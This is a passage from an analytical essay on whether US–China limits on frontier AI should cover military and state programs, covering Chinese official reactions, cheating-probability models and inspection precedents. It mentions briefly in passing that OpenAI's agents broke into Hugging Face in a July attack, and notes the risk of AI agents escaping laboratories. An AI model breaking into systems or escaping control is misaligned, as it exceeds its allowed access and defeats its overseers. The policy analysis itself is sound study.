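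That account of Chinese thinking is plausible, but the think tank inferred it and quotes no Chinese official who says so. Its best evidence is a speech in which Xi said that AI should always remain under human control. The think tank also suggests a way to test the idea. American officials could open the talks with a technical briefing on the July attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, and then take questions. The Chinese officials would presumably ask many if their government cared about losing control of AI.

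Shared fear would help with state programs too, because an AI agent that escaped from a Chinese army laboratory could be as dangerous to the Communist Party as one that escaped from OpenAI. But either side would still be tempted to cheat, because it would keep the benefits of a stronger model. The think tank argues most convincingly for steps that are worth taking even if the other side does nothing. For instance, it suggests that American labs publish their research on keeping AI under control regardless of what China publishes, since safer Chinese models would also benefit Americans.

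Support for talks also comes from inside the American nuclear weapons complex. Camp and Bachman wrote *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) at Sandia National Laboratories, which helps design the country's nuclear weapons. They proposed official talks with China on military AI, though they admitted that earlier talks had produced modest results. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to pause advanced AI development on the same day Stanley warned against disarmament. He has also called on Trump and Xi to negotiate a pause between them.

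### What Chinese officials object to

In his essay of 12 September, Dario Amodei told Chinese readers both that slowing AI down worldwide would require China's cooperation and that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger to the world. He also asked Washington to keep chips and chipmaking equipment from China and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of foreign data centres, according to Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*.

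Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesman, answered two days later. Castillo and Chan (2026), in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*, quote him as saying that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance of AI. According to the Chinese news site 中华网's summary of the briefing, *外交部：散播人工智能威胁叙事不符合任何一方利益 应推动开放包容发展* (2026), he had been asked about American companies that call Chinese AI a threat. Guo was rejecting that description of China, though Western headlines presented his answer as China's reply to the slowdown. His answer leaves open what the ministry would think of a slowdown proposed on other terms.

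Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an article the same weekend in a magazine run by China's internet regulator. According to The Insider's *Китай обвинил ИИ-компании США в разжигании конфронтации*, he complained that some countries cite national security to keep advanced technology from others, and he called AI a new arena for great-power rivalry. The Insider presents the article as part of the response to Amodei, but Chen probably wrote it earlier. He also called for China to move faster on a system for managing AI risks, Castillo and Chan report. His ministry is China's main civilian intelligence service, so his staff would help decide whether the United States had a secret program.

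*Global Times*, a state newspaper, more bluntly called the American companies hypocritical and said their real aim was to slow China's AI industry, keep American dominance and shut China out of global governance.

The Chinese and American complaints rest on opposite assumptions about who would obey. *Global Times* objects that the United States would keep its lead if both countries stopped where they were. Dodge and Hochberg fear that if only the Americans stopped, China could catch up. China could also catch up without breaking the agreement if it set the same ceiling for everyone, since developers below the ceiling could continue until they reached it. Chinese negotiators who only wanted equality might therefore prefer a common ceiling to a freeze, and American negotiators might take this as a sign of bad faith.

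Shortly before the September talks, the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV published a post setting out two conditions that many people took as Beijing's. The first was to separate genuine security threats from ordinary technological competition. The second was for the United States to prove its rules work on its own companies before asking anything of Chinese ones. CCTV singled out Anthropic and asked why the Americans hadn't first made such companies submit to outside audits.

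The Center for American Progress thinks Washington has mostly met the second condition, since it has already restricted the release of some American models but not downloadable Chinese ones. But the condition concerns companies, so even if a Chinese official insisted on it and got everything he asked for, the Pentagon could ignore the resulting limit on commercial labs.

Talks remained possible. On 28 September, after the summit in Washington, Guo called dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" and said that relations should rest on respect, fairness and reciprocity, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). Bessent's list of possible topics included AI agents that nobody controls and weapons in the hands of terrorists, which both governments can discuss without accusing each other.

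### American military AI seen from Beijing

The Chinese Defence Ministry has said much more about American military AI than the Foreign Ministry has. When asked on 11 March 2026 about American use of AI in operations against Venezuela and Iran, its spokesman, Jiang Bin, warned that unrestricted military use could let algorithms decide who lives and dies, and might lead to the world of *The Terminator*, where machines hunt people. According to the bilingual transcript in Tencent News' *人工智能军事应用应坚持由人主导、防止失控*, China also opposes using a lead in AI to seek "absolute military hegemony".

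TRT World's *China warns US military use of AI could breach ethical limits* (2026) explains that he was also responding to reports that the Pentagon had demanded unrestricted access to companies' AI. Because these reports were public, China did not need spies to learn of the demand. Dawn's *China warns US AI military use can create ‘Terminator’ world* (2026) noted that Claude was then the only frontier model running on the Pentagon's classified systems and that the Pentagon had cleared xAI's Grok for classified work.

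Chinese scholars have drawn similar conclusions. In Fudan Development Institute's *Anthropic and the Risks of Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University in Shanghai says language models are still too unreliable for lethal autonomous weapons, and that the American drive to build these models into the armed forces could set off a global arms race. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy has discussed military AI with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, since 2019, mostly focusing on how armies should use it.

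Shen Jian, China's disarmament ambassador, told a UN meeting in June that military AI had become an irreversible trend, according to Fudan's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance (2026). He wanted governments to manage the risks, and Beijing isn't asking armies to give the technology up. He could consistently accept an exemption for armed forces, and might prefer one because it would protect China's programs too.

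These Chinese statements concern the Pentagon's open use of company models, and none mentions a secret American program to build frontier AI. It is a fairly safe inference that Chinese officials would also worry about hidden work, because Jiang Bin already suspects the Americans of wanting military supremacy through AI, and intelligence services are supposed to look for what the other side conceals.

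The range of opinion inside China is also harder to judge, because officials and scholars rarely contradict the leadership in public. The visible differences are mostly about emphasis. Chen's article contains both the complaint about American restrictions and the call for better control of AI, and Xi's speech combined the case for open technology with a warning about its dangers. Someone in Beijing presumably has to decide whether openness or control matters more when the two conflict, for instance if a Chinese company wants to publish the weights of a model that is very good at hacking.

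### The program that Congress ended

A suspicious Chinese official could find support in an American program called Total Information Awareness. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, set it up in 2002, after the September 11 attacks, to search large collections of travel bookings, bank payments, phone calls and other data for signs of terrorist plots. John Poindexter, a former national security adviser to President Reagan, ran it. The prospect of the government searching their records appalled many Americans, and in September 2003 Congress cut off its funding.

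The law that ended the program still let work continue on tools for analysing foreign intelligence about terrorism, and left the details to a classified annex. Agencies could use those tools for military operations abroad, or for intelligence work done wholly overseas or wholly against people who weren't American citizens. In 2006 the journalist Shane Harris reported in *National Journal* that two of the program's main parts had moved to a research office at NSA headquarters and continued under new names.

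Congress had authorised the remaining work, so it was closer to an exempt program than a covert breach. Anyone who read the law in 2003 could see that some work would continue, but not how much. The law also protected Americans but not foreigners, which is roughly how a Chinese official might expect a limit on American AI companies to work.

The comparison has limits. Only Total Information Awareness's research tools survived, and there is no evidence that the NSA secretly rebuilt the whole scheme from them. An American reporter also published what had happened after only two and a half years, while Biopreparat lasted fourteen years under the BWC before a senior insider described it to the West. If Chinese officials take Total Information Awareness as evidence that Washington hides programs, they should also take it as evidence that Americans discover and disclose them.

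No Chinese official quoted here has cited the case. But it would be a better argument for Beijing than the false stories American double agents once fed to the Soviet Union, because anyone can read the law without having to trust a spy.

### Telling a company from a state

American officials doubt that they can treat a Chinese company as separate from the Chinese state. Chinese law requires companies to help the intelligence services, and Beijing's policy of military–civil fusion encourages civilian firms and the armed forces to share technology. Dodge and Hochberg add that Beijing uses every tool of state power to give its own companies an advantage. On this view, DeepSeek would keep a promise to stop training only as far as the Communist Party wanted it to, and even if it did stop, its engineers could go on working for the army.

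American officials can also point to what Chinese state hackers have done with commercial AI. Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 that a state-sponsored Chinese group had used Claude for 80 to 90% of the work in a spying campaign against about thirty targets. Around four of the break-ins succeeded. The hackers may have chosen an American model because the Chinese state had nothing as good, or only because using somebody else's model made the attack harder to trace.

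The American arrangement might not look very different to Beijing. The Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in the summer of 2025. A Chinese analyst would know about these contracts and the eight later agreements for classified networks, but not what the companies do under them.

The analyst would also see that outsiders cannot trace US intelligence spending. The US government publishes the total, which passed $100 billion in 2024, but not how the agencies divide it. The 145,000 chips in the earlier example would cost about $5 billion, or less than 5% of one year's spending, which shows only that the agencies could afford them. A purchase of that size would be hard to hide from the congressional committees that approve the money, though easier to hide from China.

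Americans have the same difficulty with Chinese accounts. The Pentagon estimated in 2024 that China spends 40 to 90% more on its armed forces than it announces.

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon complicates both pictures. It is good evidence that an American company can refuse a government demand and sue when the government retaliates. No leading Chinese lab has publicly done anything like it. But a Chinese analyst could equally point to the NSA's continued use of Anthropic's model and to the new rule against letting companies switch off military AI. An official would probably interpret the dispute in whichever way matched what he already believed about Washington.

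### When signing pays

A simple calculation separates the disagreement about cheating from the disagreement about what is at stake. Suppose a government is deciding whether to accept a limit. If the other side is honest, both slow down, and the benefit to each is B. If the other side has a secret program, it overtakes and the government that signed loses L. Not signing counts as zero. With p as the chance of a secret program:

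expected gain from signing = (1 − p) × B − p × L

Signing brings a positive gain when p, the chance that the rival has a secret program, is below B ÷ (B + L), where B is the benefit and L is the loss. If the loss is four times the benefit, the threshold is B ÷ 5B, or 20%. A government should then sign if it puts the chance at 15% and refuse if it puts it at 25%.

| Loss compared with benefit | Signing pays if the chance of a secret program is below |
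|---|---|
| Half as large | 67% |
| Equal | 50% |
| Twice as large | 33% |
| Four times as large | 20% |
| Nine times as large | 10% |

Nobody knows the real values of B and L, but the formula shows how two people could both put the chance of Chinese cheating at, say, 30% and still disagree about signing. Stanley talks mainly about losing a race, so his L is large. The Center for American Progress talks mainly about losing control of AI, so it values a mutual slowdown more and its B is larger.

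Monitoring matters most when a government is close to the threshold. In the earlier example, a search that found nothing lowered the estimated chance of a secret project from 30% to 11% if the monitoring was good, but only to 26% if it was poor. A government with a 20% threshold would sign in the first case and refuse in the second. If the loss were nine times the benefit, the threshold would be 10%, and the government would refuse even after the better search.

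### The trouble with insurance

Signing would be less frightening for a government that kept its own program in reserve. If the rival turned out to be cheating, that government's engineers could start catching up at once. Keeping such a program would be legal under a limit that binds only commercial labs.

Suppose both governments have a loss of 4B and think there is a 15% chance that the other has a secret program. Both should sign, with an expected gain of 0.25B each. Now suppose Washington keeps an exempt program that would cut its loss from 4B to 1.5B. If nothing else changes, its expected gain rises:

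0.85 × B − 0.15 × 1.5B ≈ 0.63B

That is more than twice as much, before the cost of the program. Only a very trusting American official would turn it down.

But Beijing can't see what the program is for. An American project that could catch up with a secret Chinese frontier model would need many of the same chips and researchers as one designed to get ahead. If Beijing notices the buildings and hiring, its estimate might rise from 15% to 30%. It could then refuse to sign or start its own program. The table assumes that once both have programs, the agreement is worth half as much, because only the companies have slowed down.

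| Who keeps a program | Chance of a secret rival project, as each sees it | Loss | Benefit | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 15% for both | 4B for both | B | 20% for both | Both sign |
| Washington only | Washington 15%, Beijing 30% | Washington 1.5B, Beijing 4B | B | Washington 40%, Beijing 20% | Beijing refuses |
| Both | 30% for both | 1.5B for both | 0.5B | 25% for both | Both refuse |

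Each government judges that it has made itself safer, but together they have lost an agreement that both wanted. Political scientists call this a security dilemma.

The last row depends heavily on the assumption about B. If the two programs were so small that the agreement kept its full value, the threshold would be 40% and both governments would still sign, despite their suspicions. But a very small program wouldn't be much use as insurance, since it couldn't catch up quickly. Spending on defence is less likely to cause trouble. A government could make its networks harder to hack without training a frontier model, and it would then lose less if a rival got ahead in cyber operations.

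Keeping the insurance program secret wouldn't solve the problem either. Beijing's suspicion might stay low for a time, but a program that was later discovered would look worse than one that Washington had announced. American officials, knowing that their own government had hidden a program, would also find it easier to believe that China had done the same.

### Where the calculation could mislead

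The formula treats every secret program as one that succeeds, which is probably its worst simplification. What matters is the chance that the rival has a program and that it gets ahead. Suppose each government thinks there is a 40% chance that the other has one. American companies own far more chips, so a Chinese program might have only a one in four chance of overtaking, while an American one might have three in four:

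Washington: 0.4 × 0.25 = 10%

Beijing: 0.4 × 0.75 = 30%

With a 20% threshold, Washington should sign and Beijing should refuse. Americans usually argue the reverse, that China is the danger and the United States takes the risk. The figures are invented, and Chinese engineers have repeatedly done more with fewer chips than foreigners expected. But unless Bessent is badly wrong about China's chip industry, Beijing has at least as much reason as Washington to fear being left behind by a secret program.

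Refusing to sign isn't safe either. A government in an open race may be overtaken anyway, and it shouldn't blame the agreement for a loss that would have happened without one. If r is the chance of that happening, signing pays when:

p < (B + r × L) ÷ (B + L)

If L is four times B and r is 10%, the threshold rises from 20% to 28%. A government that expects to lose an open race should be more willing to try an agreement, and this may apply more to Beijing than to Washington.

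A government can also leave an agreement once it discovers the other side cheating, which reduces its loss because the rival has had less time to get ahead. But if the agreement limited only companies, the government would have no obvious right to leave over a secret military program.

Dodge and Hochberg's suspicion raises another difficulty, that a government's willingness to sign may itself be evidence of its intentions. Suppose 20% of possible rivals plan to cheat and all of them would sign, while only 60% of the honest ones would, because some dislike the terms. Among those that signed, the share of cheats would be:

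0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6) ≈ 29%

That would be enough to push a government over a 20% threshold. But the effect depends on honest governments being more reluctant than dishonest ones, so terms that an honest government would happily accept would mostly remove it. Beijing's hostile reaction to Amodei's essay also suggests that it isn't eager for any agreement it can break, though it may only have disliked the parts about chips.

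The largest simplification is treating each country as one person with one set of interests. The Pentagon official responsible for AI would get much of the blame if China pulled ahead and little credit for avoiding an accident, so he has reason to exaggerate L. A company under commercial pressure might exaggerate it too. In the Soviet Union, Ovchinnikov wanted money for biology and the generals wanted to save an unsuccessful program, and the supposed American threat helped both. A Chinese or American agency that wanted a large AI program could use the other country's secrecy in the same way, whatever its analysts thought the chances were.

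## How could state programs be brought inside the limits?

The most direct way to cover state programs is a treaty in which each government limits itself as well as its companies, but this also requires armies to reveal the most. Other designs require less disclosure but also restrict armies less.

| Design | What it binds | What a government must reveal | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty with no military exception | Governments and everyone under their jurisdiction | Where its AI chips are and what they are doing, including military ones | It hides chips or keeps inspectors out |
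| Limit on chips or sites | Every large group of AI chips, whoever owns it | Where the chips are, and perhaps what they are doing | Old chips, or chips from factories nobody monitors, escape the count |
| Military allowance | Governments, up to a ceiling on military computing | How many chips its armed forces have | Better algorithms let the same chips do more each year |
| Commercial-only limit | Companies | Nothing about its own programs | The work moves to the state |

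### A treaty with no military exception

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out a fuller version of the MIRI treaty. It keeps the ceilings from the draft on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, including 10^24 operations for a new training run. But its decision-making council starts with only the United States and China, each with a veto, instead of 15 countries.

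A training run of between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre. A Chinese official could therefore stop the Pentagon from training a model with a five-hundredth of the computing power that Grok 4 used.

The treaty would control chips in four steps:

1. Within 120 days, each country would move every group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s into facilities it had declared. Owners would keep their chips, and large data centres could stay where they were.
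2. Each government would hand over a register of these chips, update it every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any.
3. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory. A factory they couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips.
4. Inspectors would check what the declared chips were doing. If they couldn't tell, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

Scher and colleagues chose 16 chips because a group that size, running at half its rated speed, would take a week to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24. They admit that such small groups would be hard to find.

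The draft also bans some research, including work on better training methods for general-purpose models, training across scattered sites and faster AI chips. Officials would interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in organisations that used to do AI research.

The ceilings would still apply to military data centres, but inspectors at sensitive sites could rely more on automated checks and have less physical access. Scher and colleagues think this would make the treaty easier for armies to accept, though other countries might find it unfair. It would also give a government that planned to cheat a reason to do so at a sensitive site, and to label more of its sites sensitive.

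The draft's worst weakness is in its rules for surprise inspections. Both members of the council have to approve each one, so Beijing and Washington could each veto inspections of their own military sites. Under the website's draft, approval would need only a majority of the 15 members. Inspections are even harder to block under the Chemical Weapons Convention, where they go ahead unless three-quarters of its council votes to stop them. A veto would look suspicious, but the other government still wouldn't know what was in the building. It would have to rely on its own intelligence agencies, which the draft encourages both governments to use anyway.

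If a country kept breaking the rules, others could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or bomb its data centres. Members would promise not to treat a justified attack as a provocation, but that promise is hard to believe between two nuclear powers. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for the treaty doesn't exist, and they name secret state projects inside member countries as one way it could fail.

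### Limits that follow the chips

The chip controls could also be adopted without the rest of the treaty. A rule might require any large group of AI chips to be kept at a registered site, with connections too slow for a big training run. A company couldn't escape the rule by taking a defence contract or giving its weights to a ministry, because it would still apply to the chips after the army bought or rented them.

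Manufacturers could eventually build the limit into the chip. One option in the MIRI draft is a lock that needs regular approval from several countries, so a country that left the treaty could no longer use its chips. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that designs able to resist a capable state would take two to five years to develop. Military leaders would still have good reason to object to chips that a rival could switch off in a crisis.

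A chip limit also needs the state's consent, because Beijing could order Huawei to make an unregistered batch for the army, and Washington could ask an American supplier to do the same. Secret production is harder when the factories and chipmaking machines are in other countries, as they are for most of the best chips today. It would become easier for China if its project to build its own machines succeeded.

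Scher and Thiergart suggest a simpler measure, keeping AI data centres off military bases. Inspectors who visit a base to count chips may also see weapons or communications equipment, and they would see less of this at a separate site. Scher and Thiergart think governments could do this within one or two years.

### An allowance for the armed forces

Governments that couldn't agree to open their military data centres might still agree to limit their size. Suppose each army could have 10,000 AI chips for any purpose, with no inspection of the work. At the speed used in the earlier examples, those chips would need about four years to repeat the Grok 4 training run:

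5 × 10^26 ÷ (10,000 × 4 × 10^14) = 1.25 × 10^8 seconds

Beijing wouldn't have to know what the Pentagon was doing with its 10,000 chips as long as Beijing could be confident that it had only 10,000. A reliable limit on chips would ease the fear that an insurance program was really an attempt to get ahead.

If the computing power needed to produce a given model keeps falling by two-thirds each year, though, negotiators would have to lower the ceiling at the same rate to keep its effect the same. Otherwise, after one year the same chips could produce a model as good as Grok 4 in 16 months, and after two years in about five months. The ceiling would also do little to stop armies from adapting existing models, since 10,000 chips could finish the retraining job in the earlier example in about two weeks.

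Arms control offers a precedent for checking such an allowance from outside. A 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union banned their intermediate-range missiles. For thirteen years, it let inspectors at the gates of former missile factories weigh and sometimes x-ray any vehicle large enough to carry a missile, though they couldn't enter the factories. Inspectors at the gate of a military data centre could similarly count chips going in and out, but they couldn't stop someone from carrying out a finished model on a pocket-sized hard drive.

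### What nuclear inspectors leave alone

Nuclear inspection rules separate civilian from military activity. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, countries without nuclear weapons must let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect all their peaceful nuclear material. The treaty recognises the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China as nuclear-weapon states and doesn't require them to accept any inspections.

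West Germany and Japan objected to this in the 1960s because their nuclear industries would bear the cost of inspections and risk losing trade secrets, while their American competitors wouldn't. President Johnson responded in December 1967 by offering to open American nuclear activities to the agency, except those with direct national security significance. Britain made a similar offer, and the other three countries later signed agreements of their own, known as voluntary-offer agreements.

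The American agreement with the IAEA took effect in 1980. The government gives the agency a list of eligible civilian sites, from which it can later remove sites, and the agency chooses which to inspect. The agency usually chooses very few, because it has little money and the United States may legally make nuclear weapons anyway. A later agreement, in force from 2009, gives inspectors wider access, but its national security exclusion lets the United States refuse any access that it decides would expose activities of direct national security significance, or places and information connected with them.

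These agreements helped answer the complaint about unequal treatment and gave inspectors experience in advanced plants, but they didn't limit anyone's weapons. The world's stock of nuclear warheads kept growing until 1986, sixteen years after the NPT took effect. Washington and Moscow restricted their arsenals only through separate treaties, such as the 1991 START treaty, which allowed each side 6,000 deployed warheads.

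Countries without nuclear weapons have a narrower exception. The standard inspection agreement lets them withdraw nuclear material from inspection for a military use that the NPT doesn't ban, mainly as fuel for submarine reactors. The government has to tell the agency how much it is withdrawing, promise not to make weapons from it and return it to inspection when the military use ends. It doesn't have to share military secrets or get the work approved. Some submarine fuel would also work in a bomb, so a government could use this clause to keep bomb material away from inspectors for years. No country used it in the treaty's first fifty years, though Australia and Brazil have since begun talks with the agency about their planned submarines.

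A similar clause for AI would let an army withdraw declared chips from inspection if it reported the number and promised not to use them for a forbidden training run. But the army could break that promise within months and leave no physical trace, whereas inspectors can at least measure submarine fuel when it is returned.

Civilian inspections do much more in countries that have given up nuclear weapons. If material disappears from a Japanese power plant, for example, it could mean that Japan has broken the NPT. Scher and colleagues report that the IAEA monitors more than 700 facilities, using over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. Iraq was still able to run a secret weapons program in the 1980s, partly at a site that inspectors were visiting, because they checked only the material Iraq had declared. The agency responded in 1997 with a stronger model agreement that lets inspectors look for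 undeclared material.

A limit on commercial AI alone would put the United States and China in the position of the five nuclear-weapon states. Moving chips from an American company to the Pentagon would not violate the limit. Inspections could still show whether companies were complying, and could train inspectors for later, as the nuclear-weapon states' voluntary-offer agreements did. But inspecting companies would reveal very little about state programs.

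### Inspections that reveal too much

Armies that aren't cheating still have reason to keep inspectors out, because inspectors who can find a banned weapon can often also learn how to attack the base they are searching. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this is the main reason governments so seldom agree to limit their weapons. No agreement will work if inspections thorough enough to catch cheating expose too much and safer ones miss too much.

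Their mathematical model starts with a government that is deciding whether to cheat without any inspections. Leaving out a small discount for delay, an agreement can hold if:

[λ + τ × (1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

Here λ is the chance that secret work produces a weapon in a given period, and τ is the chance that the rival detects the work if it hasn't yet succeeded. S is the value the agreement saves by avoiding an arms race, G is what the cheat gains from a finished weapon, and k is the cost of the work. The left side is what a cheat can expect to lose, and the right side is the temptation to cheat.

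Suppose λ is 10%, S is 10, G is 60 and k is 1. The temptation is 5. If a rival's spies have a 20% chance of detecting the work, the expected loss is only 2.8 and the government cheats:

[0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9] × 10 = 2.8

If inspectors raise the chance to 70%, the expected loss is 7.3 and the agreement holds, provided they learn nothing else of value. If they also learn enough to make an attack attractive, the other government may break the agreement.

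Coe and Vaynman's model assumes that everyone finds out as soon as a secret weapon is finished. This fits a nuclear test better than an AI system, which a government could use quietly for years. If the finished system stayed secret, a state that cheated would have less to fear, and inspectors would have to be better than the model implies.

Coe and Vaynman test their argument on Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War. These arms races account for almost 40% of the world's arms spending over two centuries. In the most striking case, they conclude that Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it feared the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, though by then Iraq had no weapons program to hide. The fear was reasonable, since American officials admitted in 1999 that US spies had worked undercover on the inspection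 teams. The obstruction kept other governments suspicious and contributed to the 2003 invasion.

In the 1920s and 1930s Britain resisted inspections that might reveal its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them because it couldn't otherwise be sure about Germany. The most successful agreement of the period limited large warships, which spies could count. Coe and Vaynman found that the same conflict between inspection and secrecy affected nearly every American–Soviet negotiation. Most of the resulting agreements covered weapons that each side could monitor without entering the other's territory.

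This is good evidence that governments worry about what inspectors will learn, but weaker evidence that this worry matters more than anything else. The sample consists of three groups of cases, mostly involving the same few powers, although spending on arms makes it look large. Governments can also use secrecy as an excuse, as Russian officials did when they stalled the Trilateral visits. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether an army is protecting legitimate secrets or hiding a violation.

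One advantage of a cap on AI training runs is that inspectors would need to know how much computing a military site had done, but not which targets it had studied. They would still learn the site's location and capacity, which would help anyone planning to bomb it.

### When military and civilian work look alike

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, classify a technology by how easily an outsider can tell its military uses from its civilian ones, and by how widely armies and the economy use it. The first affects how closely inspectors have to look, and the second affects how many unrelated secrets they might see while looking.

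| | Used for a few purposes | Used almost everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell military from civilian** | Long-range missiles: agreements had many ways to check compliance | Warships and aircraft: agreements relied on intelligence or limited access |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear technology: agreements needed intrusive inspections, which governments could accept | Drones, cyber weapons and anti-satellite weapons: almost no agreements |

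Vaynman and Volpe call the last group a "dead zone". Their evidence covers 24 weapons technologies, which they intend as a complete set, so they can't have picked only the ones that suited them. But 24 is a small number of cases to spread over four groups, and they used their own judgment to group the technologies, knowing how the negotiations had ended. Some technologies in the dead zone are also fairly new, so governments have had less time to negotiate about them, though the failed Cold War talks on anti-satellite weapons suggest that this isn't the whole explanation.

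The two papers share an author and a central idea, so neither independently confirms the other. Both also allow that politics can affect the outcome. According to New Books Network's page on her later book, *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), Vaynman argues that changes of leadership or social unrest can make arms control possible. An AI agreement that looks hopeless today might therefore become possible under different leaders.

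Military biology is hard to tell from civilian biology, and the negotiators of the Biological Weapons Convention avoided this problem by leaving out inspections. That made it easier for the Soviet Union to cheat.

AI seems to belong in the dead zone because the same model can help an army and a hospital, and both may rent chips from the same data centre. But how hard an agreement is to verify depends on what inspectors must tell apart. Under a limit that covers only commercial labs, two identical training runs in the same building could have different legal status. Under a treaty with no military exception, inspectors would only have to tell large training runs from other work, though that is also difficult.

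Exempting armies makes a limit easier to accept but harder to check. Governments could make checking easier by putting military and commercial chips in separate buildings, though each army would then have to say where the buildings holding its chips were.

### Opening a military data centre

One objection to all the designs that cover the state is that no army will let a rival's inspectors into its data centres. The American and Russian governments let each other's inspectors into nuclear missile bases under New START, but those inspectors mostly counted things. Someone checking a data centre may need to know what its computers have been doing.

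The Chemical Weapons Convention already has a way to protect secrets during an inspection, called managed access. A country that faces a surprise inspection can remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off its computers. This works for chemical weapons because the inspectors are looking for chemicals. AI inspectors would be looking for evidence of what the computers had run, and logging the computers off would hide that evidence.

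Baker and colleagues propose solving this with checks that examine secret data without showing it to anyone. The army would keep a sealed record of everything its chips had done, and a computer that both sides trusted would repeat samples of the work and report only whether the results matched the record. Engineers would still have to ensure that neither government had tampered with the computer and that the army couldn't pass off false records as real ones.

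| Method | State of development |
|---|---|
| Managed access | In use for chemical and nuclear inspections, but not designed for data centres |
| Cameras, seals and interviews | In use by nuclear inspectors |
| Intelligence and whistleblowers | Available now, but nobody knows how well they would work |
| Security features in chips | Some are common, but not yet reliable against a determined owner |
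| Taps on network cables, with confidential analysis | Research proposal |
| Power sensors, with confidential repetition of the work | Research proposal; the sensors and trusted computers for this purpose still need to be built |

For now, the objection mostly holds for detailed checks. It is weaker against simpler measures, such as registering chips or watching the gate of a separate site. These measures could support a limit on the number of military chips well before anyone could check every training run.

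*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that American drug companies lobbied in the 1990s against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because they feared losing trade secrets. A limit on commercial labs would avoid the army's objections but would still face objections from companies.

### Starting with the companies

A government could still choose to limit companies first because they do most of the known frontier work and governments already know how to regulate them. The United States and China could each begin under their own laws, without foreign inspectors or an agreement about military sites. A limit lasting a few months would probably slow state programs too, since they depend on the companies' models.

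Complete inspections could be many years away. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* points out that the IAEA settled its model inspection agreement only in the early 1970s, thirteen years after it was founded. The paper also puts trial inspections of data centres late in its own plan. If AI is dangerous enough to need a limit soon, refusing to start until armies are included could mean that nobody is limited.

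The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 offers some support for starting with what governments can check. It banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater, but allowed tests underground, which were hard to detect. The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout. However, the United States and the Soviet Union then carried out more tests underground than they had in total before the treaty. Governments didn't agree on a complete ban until 1996, and it still hasn't taken effect.

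A limit on commercial labs alone could similarly push AI development into places it didn't cover. Moving nuclear tests underground at least reduced fallout, but a dangerous AI model could escape from a military laboratory as easily as from a company. If the most advanced models were built in a classified program, fewer outsiders could examine them or warn the public about them, and the rival government would know less about how capable they were.

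A limit that exempts state programs could also become permanent. Agencies that gained staff, money and a technical lead under the exemption would have reasons to defend it. The nuclear-weapon states have kept their exemption under the Non-Proliferation Treaty for more than fifty years. Scher and colleagues argue that even if the American and Chinese governments both paused, developers in other countries could probably catch up within a couple of years unless those countries joined the pause.

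Limiting companies first is easiest to justify if the limit is short and expires unless governments accept one for themselves. The limit should also cover classified contracts and forbid companies from giving their model weights to the state for further training. An expiry date would free American companies from the limit if China refused to include its military, but a government that wanted the limit to fail could wait for it to expire.

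Governments could also report on their own programs before agreeing to limit them. Scher and colleagues describe one path in which Washington and Beijing would exchange confidential reports each year on their most consequential AI systems and data centres, and would warn each other before large training runs. Binding limits would come later. Reports can be false, but they would give intelligence agencies claims to check, and a government caught lying would have broken its own promise.

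Each country could also restrain its state program under its own law. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that if the US government took over advanced AI development, Congress should create a board of technical experts with the power to block new training runs. Staff could call an emergency halt, and a separate team would work on ways to verify an international agreement. Beijing would have little reason to trust an American board it couldn't observe. But the board could stop a reckless project even without a treaty, and its members could tell Congress if the project broke the rules.
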